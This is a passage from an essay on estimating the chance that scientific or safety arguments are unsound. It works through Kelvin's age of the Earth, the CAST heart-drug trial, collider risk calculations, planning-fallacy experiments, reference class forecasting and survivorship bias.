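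John Perry, an engineer who had been Kelvin's assistant, found the real error in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published his objection in *Nature* in 1895. Perry thought it hopeless to look for a slip in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he questioned the assumption that heat moves no more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface. If the interior can flow, even very slowly, currents carry heat upwards and keep the rock hot beneath a thin solid lid. The cooled layer then stops thickening, and the temperature near the surface keeps rising steeply with depth. Kelvin had calculated the Earth's age from the steepness of that rise, which would barely change over time if Perry was right. With a lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly mixed fluid, the measurements fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Modern computer calculations confirm Perry's reasoning.

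A contemporary could have noticed that Kelvin's result depended on the behaviour of rock nobody had seen. Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the Earth's response to tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle were as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock could be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years, as cobbler's wax does over months. He chose this example because Kelvin liked to show that corks rise and bullets sink through a layer of wax within a year. Many geologists also believed that mountains float on denser rock, which requires a mantle that can flow.

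Kelvin's published reply, in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, opens by denying that rock conducts heat better when hotter. Perry had suggested several ways heat could move faster at depth, and Kelvin's denial does not rule out convection. By Goldman's test of how well experts answer each other, this was a poor sign for Kelvin.

Hardly anyone drew that conclusion. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay had told Kelvin that he could not understand the physicists' reasons for limiting the Earth's age, and Kelvin had answered that Ramsay could understand them if he gave his mind to it. According to the American Scientist article, nobody gave their mind to it until Perry. Biologists then welcomed Perry's conclusion but admitted they could not follow his argument. Geologists took it as proof that their intuition was better than simple physics, although their own estimates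 were as wrong as Kelvin's and often worse.

### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack can leave damaged muscle that produces extra beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors who have these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless a shock restores the normal one. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent deaths. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, a research review, notes that hospitals treated extra beats for two decades without empirical evidence.

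The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began to test this belief in 1987. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed (1,727 of the first 2,309). They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

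| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 people who took the drugs. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. The result surprised even the trial's safety board, according to a 1989 editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. In the final count, reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

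The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient who entered the comparison, so that part of the reasoning was right. But the conclusion also depended on two assumptions. The first was that the extra beats caused deaths, instead of just accompanying the damage that did. The second was that the drugs did nothing else harmful to an injured heart. Counting heartbeats could not test either assumption, and the second was false.

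Some people had seen the gap. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description of the trial by its sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, explains that beta blockers had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but that it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmia. More direct evidence came from a 1980 trial in which researchers gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine patients on the drug and one on placebo died within six weeks. Yet among the patients whose heartbeats the researchers could still record, severe arrhythmias were much rarer on the drug (8 per cent against 38). Few people could have learned from this trial at the time, because it was not published until 1993. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues,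 2010) lists this class of drugs among the well-known cases of selective publication.

Philosophers disagree about how much the episode counts against reasoning from mechanisms. Leefmann (2021) compares two accounts in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should not rely on mechanisms that are complex and poorly understood, and that randomised trials often do better. Holman replies that the experts had never agreed. Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory that extra heartbeats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The US drug regulator and the drug companies organised a conference to decide what evidence a new drug would need for approval. Most of the speakers favoured the industry's position, and the conference settled on evidence that a drug reduced extra beats, rather than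 evidence that it reduced deaths.

Both accounts can be right. The mechanism predicted survival poorly, and commercial interests hid how many experts doubted it. Anyone at the time who looked into who disagreed and who was paying would have had good reason to wait for the trial.

### Szilard's chain reaction

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transmutation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013), the report in *The Times* described breaking up nuclei with accelerated protons and briefly mentioned the recently discovered neutron.

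Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge, so they repel each other. Few protons hit a nucleus, and accelerating all of them takes far more energy than the few hits release. A neutron has no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. Szilard realised that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would become two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

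Szilard knew of no such element. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. His 1934 patent application relied partly on particles made of several neutrons bound together, which nobody had shown to exist. He could not interest the physicists he told about the idea. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and the question became whether the splitting released enough new neutrons.

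Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi what he thought of a chain reaction. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when Rabi asked what he meant, said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote if people might die of it. Fermi's team produced the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The American Nuclear Society says Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. That gives his 1933 version too much credit, because it lacked the element and the reaction that made the concept work.

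Someone who read Szilard's patent in 1934 could reasonably have put it aside. But a contemporary could also have noticed that Rutherford's claim was broader than his evidence. He said that people were unlikely ever to get useful power from atoms, though his experience was mainly with charged particles. It is harder to show that something is impossible, which requires ruling out every way of doing it, than to show that it might be possible, which requires only one way that could work if certain facts turn out right. Szilard's reasoning justified only a small probability, but because of it he knew what discovery to look for and understood the importance of fission as soon as he heard about it.

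Three famous cases cannot show how often such arguments fail, because people remember the cases for how they ended. But Kelvin's calculation and the case for the heart drugs both failed because of something they left out. Heat conduction works as Kelvin thought, and the drugs did suppress extra beats, so a reader who checked only the written steps would have accepted both arguments.

### The chance that an argument is unsound

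Ord and colleagues show how to include this possibility in an estimate. Let X be the event in question, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The reader also needs the chance that the argument is unsound and the probability of the event in that case.

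Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, the reader thinks a catastrophe is still very unlikely, again one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If a report calls a catastrophe impossible, P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero.

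An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) is roughly what the reader would believe from the other evidence alone. If Kelvin's argument was sound, there was almost no chance that the Earth was more than 400 million years old. Suppose a reader in 1890 thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a calculation about the Earth's unseen interior was unsound. Without the calculation, they would have thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the geologists were right and the Earth was older than that. They should then have given the greater age a probability of about 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8). Perry's objection in *Nature* should have raised the figure further, because it showed a specific way the calculation could fail.

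### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds. A theory is general background knowledge, such as Newton's account of gravity. A model applies the theory to a particular problem, for example by choosing which planets to include when predicting the path of an asteroid. A calculation turns the model into a number. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C means that the calculation is correct, the probability that the argument is sound is

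P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Ord and colleagues require only that a theory or model be adequate, because a strictly false one can still be accurate enough, as Newton's theory of gravity is for most asteroids. They treat the correctness of the calculation as independent of the theory and model, because people can make arithmetic mistakes with a good model or a bad one. Someone who thinks the theory is 99 per cent likely to be adequate, the model 90 per cent likely to be adequate and the calculation 99 per cent likely to be correct should give the whole argument about 88 per cent, and could improve that estimate most by examining the model.

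Calculation errors can be simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Models can also be wrong, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers were experts in physics who knew that a mistake could be deadly, but they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

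Ord and colleagues classify Kelvin's estimate as a failure of theory because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The American Scientist article shows that the error was instead in the model, which treated the Earth as a rigid solid. The theory of heat conduction was adequate and the calculation was correct. The heart drugs are also best classified as a failure of the model, because the picture of how they affected survival was incomplete. Calculations are the easiest part for an outsider to check, but neither error was in a calculation.

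### What error rates can tell you

Counting retractions is one way to estimate how often scientific papers are unsound. Ord and colleagues cite a study of the medical database MEDLINE that found about 6 retractions for every 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This suggests that the one-in-a-thousand chance in their example is optimistic.

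Retractions are a poor measure of unsound arguments. Journals retract papers only for serious problems that somebody has noticed, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher than the retraction rate. But some retractions are for misconduct, and biomedical papers may contain more errors than physics papers. Retraction counts also miss mistakes like Kelvin's, since journals don't normally retract a paper because a reasonable assumption later proves wrong.

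Other figures concern mistakes in calculation. Studies of hospital drug charts found errors in 1.2 to 31 per cent of cases, with a median of about 5 per cent, and 15 to 40 per cent of these errors were in the dose. That implies a wrong dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues suggest that people who assess risks make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. This is a reasonable guess, based on the assumption that these people are better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to correct themselves.

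Smaller errors are common in published work. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in about 11 per cent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in about 88 per cent of them. Most such errors probably don't change the conclusion, so these figures overstate the chance that an argument is unsound. None of the studies measured how often the main argument of a safety report fails, which is what a reader of one needs to know. The evidence supports only the claim that an estimated chance of error far below one in a thousand needs special justification.

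### The collider calculations

Before the Large Hadron Collider, physicists assessed the risks of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, including the risk that it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. A 1999 analysis considered strangelets that cosmic rays might produce in open space. Magnetic fields would slow them, newly forming stars would absorb them, and those stars would then explode. The number of exploding stars that astronomers observe therefore limits how often this can happen. The analysis concluded that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

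Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. With a chance of error of only 1 in 10,000 at each step, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent.

That is more than a million times the estimated annual risk. Readers can therefore learn very little from the estimate's small size until they consider what would follow if one of the 30 steps were wrong.

In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. Part of the case relied on the Earth's survival. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year. Ord and colleagues take the episode to show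 that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. It also shows that finding a flaw need not raise the risk estimate, since the repaired argument gave a tighter upper limit than the strangelet analysis.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues asked how confident someone would have to be to accept the risk. The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, not counting future generations. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, then

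P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Suppose the chance that the safety argument is unsound is only 1 in 10,000. The probability of a disaster if the argument is unsound must then be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues consider it overly bold to assume such a low value without justifying it, and conclude that the existing safety report should not have been the last word.

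Their conclusion depends mainly on P(X | not A), the probability of a disaster if the safety argument is unsound, which they say people know very little about. A physicist could reply that there was never much reason to expect a disaster, and that the collider became no more dangerous when the earlier arguments about black holes lost support. This is a good reason to choose a low number, but a handful of cases cannot show that it is below 0.15 per cent. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2,000 unsound safety arguments with no disasters. The physicist therefore has to rely on more physics, which could also be wrong. The collider has since operated without a disaster, but that would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in a million.

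### The same correction lowers high estimates

The formula gives an average of two probabilities, weighted by how likely the argument is to be sound. Very low estimates usually go up because almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, very high estimates go down. Suppose an argument implies that an event is 99 per cent likely. A reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is unsound, and would give the event 5 per cent in that case. The result is

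0.99 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.708,

or about 71 per cent. The table shows how the answer changes with the reader's two judgements.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Event 5% likely if it is unsound | Event 50% likely if it is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94% |
| 30% | 71% | 84% |
| 50% | 52% | 75% |

A person who doubts an argument that a disaster is very likely should therefore be less worried, but often only somewhat less. If a reader would give the disaster a 5 per cent chance without the argument, a 50 per cent chance that the argument is unsound still leaves the disaster more likely than not. The reader would have to be about 95 per cent sure that the argument was unsound to bring the estimate down to 10 per cent.

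Readers can easily apply the correction twice by mistake. A forecaster's figure of 99 per cent may be what the argument implies if it is sound, or it may be the forecaster's overall view, which already allows for the possibility of error. Only the first kind of figure needs the whole correction. The probability without the argument also has to come from a separate source, such as the record of similar claims, because an estimate that uses the argument's own premises still depends on the argument.

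### Does this make every risk worrying?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not make dropping a pencil too dangerous, even though nobody can prove that it will not destroy the world and any argument for its safety might be unsound. They say that nobody knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a disaster, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause one. The two tiny risks cancel out and should not affect the decision. The collider was different because physicists had described specific ways in which running it might be dangerous, and nobody had done the same for leaving it switched off.

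A formula that allows for the chance that a safety argument is wrong still needs a probability for the event if the argument fails. The formula does not supply that probability, so a critic can make any risk look large, even one that relies on a far-fetched mechanism, by choosing a high number. The critic should have to defend that number, just as anyone writing a safety report has to defend theirs. If an argument that a bridge will stand proves unsound, that does not justify giving its collapse a 50 per cent chance when thousands of similar bridges are standing.

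The size of the loss matters too. Adding one in a million to the chance of a billion deaths means 1,000 more expected deaths, but adding it to the chance of a house fire makes no practical difference. The correction is also small relative to ordinary probabilities. In an example from Ord and colleagues, an allowance for error that doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent raises a risk of 10 per cent to only 10.001 per cent.

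Nor does the formula make all very small probabilities suspect. People can calculate the chance of winning a lottery with confidence because they understand how it works and have seen many draws. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept safety reports as they stand. The one-in-a-billion risk from the earlier example then becomes

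0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still about a hundred times the reported figure.

### How a second argument helps

A reader can never rule out error, but a second argument for the same conclusion can make that possibility matter much less. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, either one would rule out a disaster if sound, and the chance of a disaster if both are unsound is one in a thousand.

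| Arguments for safety | Chance that all of them are unsound | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million |
| Two, where the second fails in 20% of the cases in which the first does | 0.2% | 1 in 500,000 |

The second argument cuts the risk by a factor of 100 if the two are independent, but only by a factor of 5 if they often fail together. A second argument helps most when it relies on different theories and data from the first.

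Giddings and Mangano give three arguments against a black hole disaster. They first argue that any black hole would quickly decay, and then that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge, so the cosmic-ray argument would cover it. Their third argument is based on white dwarfs and neutron stars. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail, but they are not fully independent, because the same two people wrote them and they share some physics.

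Kelvin had two arguments about the Earth's age, one from the Earth's heat and one from the Sun's. Their agreement probably made him more confident, but both were wrong, because he treated the Earth as rigid and did not know that nuclear fusion powers the Sun. The agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because his range for the Earth was 24 million to 400 million years, and a limit of 100 million for the Sun could easily fall inside it by chance.

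Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and using other theories and models to predict the same risk. They also suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively, another try to show that it is real, and each criticise the other's work. They think such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, though they give no measurements to support this. The methods catch different mistakes. Anyone who repeated Kelvin's calculation would have confirmed it, while a team assigned to argue that the Earth was older might have asked, as Perry did, whether its interior could flow.

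## What do past errors show about a new claim?

A reader who allows for the chance that an argument is unsound must estimate how likely its conclusion would be without the argument. Readers usually base this estimate on the record of similar cases. The best guides are records of everyday tasks and building projects, where people have repeatedly made the same kind of mistake and somebody has written down the results.

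### Theses and deadlines

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would hand in their final-year theses. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days. The 33 who had finished two semesters later, when the records ended, took 55.5 days on average, and fewer than a third of the students met their own prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by the date they had given.

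Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named this the **planning fallacy**: people feel confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. In a second experiment, students were on average 74 per cent sure of finishing a school project by the date they gave, but only 37 per cent did. *Backward planning*, a later article, cites studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work tasks. However, students who expected to need longer for their theses tended to take longer (r = 0.77), so their knowledge of their own work helped to rank the projects by duration, even though the dates they predicted were too early.

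When other students thought aloud while making a prediction, 71 per cent of their remarks were about their plans for the task and only 7 per cent were about their past experience. Buehler and colleagues then tested whether reminding people of the past would help. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in either one or two weeks. Some students first described how earlier assignments had gone. Others did this and also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and how that might happen.

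| | No reminder | Recalled past assignments | Recalled them and applied them to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time (days) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual time (days) | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error, early or late (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference to the students' predictions until they connected it to the new task. Then the optimism disappeared, but the average error stayed the same because their predictions were too late about as often as too early.

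In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken and ignoring whatever seems special about the new one. He writes that the answer will sound hideously long and will be true. But the experiments suggest that it may be too long. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment roughly three to five days before. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish, the observers relied more on past experience and overestimated the time.

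### Roads, railways and bridges

Governments have made the same correction with better records. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes **reference class forecasting**. A planner collects similar finished projects, compares their costs with the estimates, and places the new project in the resulting distribution. The planner doesn't try to predict which problems will arise.

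Kahneman's own experience shows the difference this can make. He once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

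Flyvbjerg helped the British government turn past overruns into percentages to add to a new estimate, known as uplifts.

| | Average past overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

Consultants first used these figures in 2004, on a plan for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism. According to the rail uplifts, a total budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and £400 million had an 80 per cent chance. Edinburgh later built a tram line under a different business case, which put the cost at £498.1 million. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the line cost £776 million, 56 per cent more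 than that estimate, and opened three years late.

A single tram line cannot show whether the uplifts work. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the government made the method compulsory in 2003. Their average overrun was 5 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in an earlier study for the Treasury. But the earlier study covered large public projects in general, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to overrun least. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects.

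Park's comparison with 68 American projects is more convincing, because most of those were roads too. British planners set budgets that should have been enough half the time, and 62 per cent of projects stayed within them. American planners, who did not use the method, aimed to keep 70 per cent of projects within budget and achieved 53 per cent. With so few projects, chance could explain why the British figure was above its target, but probably not why the American figure fell short. Individual British projects still ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over. As with the students, the estimates were no longer far too optimistic on average, but many still missed by a wide margin.

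These cases are favourable because there were many similar projects (172 for roads alone), their accounts recorded what they cost, and the process seems to have been stable. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over 70 years. He blames the errors on both honest optimism and deliberate underestimates by people who wanted their projects approved. A planner who uses the uplifts doesn't need to know which affected a particular estimate, as long as the mixture stays the same. Park notes that the mixture may change, because promoters who expect someone to raise their estimates may submit lower ones.

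Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found the results generally favourable, with important reservations. Some critics attribute overruns to complexity and ordinary error instead of bias. In a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some worthwhile ones. Another study, based on simulated decisions, started from the distribution of past cases and updated it with a model of the particular project. The combination had a smaller error than either alone, as one would expect from Bayes' rule when each contains information the other lacks.

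New technologies meet none of the three conditions well. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) points out that there is no historical fleet of fusion power plants to learn from. Planners can use the overruns of other large projects, but they don't know how well those apply to fusion. Flyvbjerg says that the right reference class is harder to choose when a technology is unfamiliar, and that past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

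### One tunnel in two classes

Choosing a class can be difficult even when there are plenty of data. Suppose engineers estimate that a railway tunnel will cost £100 million. As a rail project, it needs a budget of £140 million for an even chance of not exceeding it. As a tunnel, it needs £123 million. Both figures come from real projects and neither involves a mistake. (For an 80 per cent chance, the two budgets are £157 million and £155 million, so the choice of class would hardly matter.)

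This is the **reference class problem**. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one a person uses. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes a 1949 statement of the problem by Hans Reichenbach. A narrower class, such as railway tunnels through wet clay under a city, may contain only three projects, and a complete description of the new tunnel fits only that tunnel. In one study of 52 projects, included in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues, matching projects on more properties made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects remained.

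Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that the reference class problem affects all theories of probability except those that say too little to explain why probabilities should guide decisions. Philosophers have often treated it as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek holds that every probability is relative to a condition. The tunnel's probability of an overrun given that it is a rail project and its probability given that it is a tunnel are therefore both correct, and they don't conflict. He concedes that he has not explained which one the engineers should use.

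*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* goes further and holds that the problem "is not actually a problem", because people construct probabilities with models. On that view, the two budgets reflect two models, but the engineers still have to ask for one sum of money. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* is more useful to someone who makes many predictions at once, since statistical tools can then make the problem much smaller. It acknowledges that these tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, which is what a disputed technical question usually is.

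Knowledge of how the system works can help someone choose a reference class when statistics cannot. If digging accounts for most of the tunnel's cost and uncertainty, other tunnels are a better guide than other railways, but if the risk lies in the signalling, other railways are better. This choice requires object-level analysis before anyone looks up a base rate.

### Reference class or analogy?

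Yudkowsky objects that many supposed reference classes are only analogies. He describes a person who picks about five historical events that ended the same way, adds the disputed case as a sixth, and predicts the same outcome for it. An opponent replies with five other events, and neither can show that their set is the right one. He calls this "reference class tennis". He points out that the experiments supporting the use of past cases asked people about a new task of the same sort as past ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping.

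He proposes testing whether the new case is as similar to the members of the class as they are to each other. If it is less similar, the person is reasoning by analogy. A new railway tunnel passes when the class is other railway tunnels. Analogies can still suggest what might happen, but how often an outcome occurred among them means little, because the person chose them after seeing how they ended.

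The economist Robin Hanson defends reasoning from classes of past events, even about something without close precedent. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly machine intelligence might change the economy, he compared that change with earlier accelerations in growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up by a factor of nearly 280 the first time and 60 the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

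Hanson prefers such comparisons because people can invent a plausible causal story about almost any new event and have no way to test it. He would rather rely on concepts that have proved useful in many familiar cases than on ones devised for the event in question. This is a fair criticism of untested models, but a class with two members has the same weakness. Nobody can tell from two jumps how often jumps occur or how much their size varies. The two jumps do refute the claim that growth has never accelerated so much.

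Yudkowsky's test is also less clear-cut than it looks. Someone who uses the last ten years to predict when they will finish this year's shopping has judged that this year is like those years, and has chosen ten years instead of five. That judgement is easy because the person knows what makes the shopping late and has no reason to think it has changed. With a new technology, people often disagree about the causes, so neither side can use a reference class to settle the dispute without first arguing that the same causes apply.

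### When earlier warnings were wrong

People often use a reference class to dismiss a warning because earlier predictions of disaster were wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of new technologies of some type are dangerous, and experts warn about 90 per cent of those. How strongly a warning indicates danger then depends on how often experts also warn about harmless technologies.

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 technologies are dangerous, and that 90 of those 100 draw a warning. If 20 per cent of the 9,900 harmless technologies also draw one, that adds 1,980 warnings. Only 90 of the 2,070 technologies that draw a warning, or about 4.3 per cent, are then dangerous.

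| Harmless cases that draw a warning | False warnings for each true one | Danger after a warning | Danger if there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 66 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Frequent false alarms weaken a warning, but they do not make it evidence of safety. If experts warn about harmless and dangerous technologies equally often, a warning leaves the probability of danger at 1 per cent. It would lower that probability only if experts warned about harmless technologies more often than about dangerous ones, and a list of failed predictions does not show that they do.

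Even good experts are usually wrong when they warn of rare dangers. In the first row of the table, 22 out of 23 warnings are false, but each warning still more than quadruples the estimated probability of danger. A critic who lists 22 failed warnings is accurate but gives no reason to ignore the experts. To estimate how often the experts raise false alarms, the critic would also need to count the harmless technologies they said nothing about, which people seldom record.

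A listener can learn about a warner in the same way. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the warner raises false alarms in 20 per cent of harmless cases or in 60 per cent. Each false alarm triples the odds of the higher rate, so after two of them its probability is 90 per cent. The next warning raises the probability of danger only to about 1.6 per cent. But each time the warner correctly stays silent about something harmless, the odds of the higher rate halve, so someone who remembers only the alarms will conclude much too quickly that the warner is indiscriminate.

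Some warnings look false because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases, and most of the ozone layer survived. Its survival doesn't show that the warning was wrong, because the restrictions limited the damage.

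### Safe trials lower the starting probability

Past false warnings are evidence about the people who gave them, while past safe trials are evidence about the danger itself and can lower the 1 per cent that the calculation started with. The two are easy to confuse because one event can be both a false alarm and a safe trial.

Suppose critics warned about every one of 300 chemical plants built to the same design, and each plant then ran for a year without an explosion. The warnings were worthless, since the critics gave them for every plant, but the 300 safe years are good evidence about the design. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an explosion in the next plant's first year as (0 + 1) / (300 + 2), or about 0.3 per cent. The rule assumes that all the plants are alike and that nobody knew anything about the risk beforehand. If the critics had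 instead warned about 300 unrelated things, such as a bridge, a food dye and a vaccine, and been wrong each time, their record would show that they warn too readily, but it would be almost no evidence about whether a new chemical plant is safe.

A record of false alarms and a record of safe trials can lead to the same probability of danger. If the probability starts at 1 per cent, a warning from experts who raise alarms in 60 per cent of harmless cases raises it to 1.5 per cent. A warning from more careful experts, who raise alarms in 20 per cent of harmless cases, gives the same result if safe trials have already lowered the starting point to 0.3 per cent. But if the record cast doubt only on the earlier warners, a warning from a new, careful expert should raise the probability from 1 per cent to 4.3 per cent, because the record gave no evidence that the technology itself was safer.

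### Records that only survivors can keep

The record of past disasters cannot include human extinction, whatever the risk has been. As Tegmark and Bostrom noted about the Brookhaven collider, people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

The same effect can hide disasters that fall short of extinction. Imagine that a great catastrophe strikes 50 of 100 inhabited planets and kills everyone on 45 of them. People remain on 55 planets, and only 5 of those have a record of a catastrophe. If the survivors pooled their records, they would put the rate at 9 per cent instead of 50.

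Some evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone survived. Craters on the Moon record how often large asteroids pass through this part of the solar system, and fossils show how long other species lasted. The length of human history may also be informative, although philosophers disagree about how far people may treat their own survival as evidence. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019), in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk from natural causes had been one in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been

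(1 − 1/87,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" concludes that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is probably lower than one in 87,000 a year, and argues that survivorship bias is unlikely to distort this limit much. It adds that the limit doesn't apply to dangers that earlier humans never faced. Someone who answers a warning about a new weapon by pointing out that humanity has always survived is therefore relying on a record of different dangers.

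### Were most past theories false?

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about whether the failures of past theories should make people doubt present ones. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Larry Laudan (1981) listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of combustion and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He suggested that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that do not. Laudan wanted to show that success is not a reliable sign of truth. The further inference that today's successful theories are probably false too is called the **pessimistic induction**.

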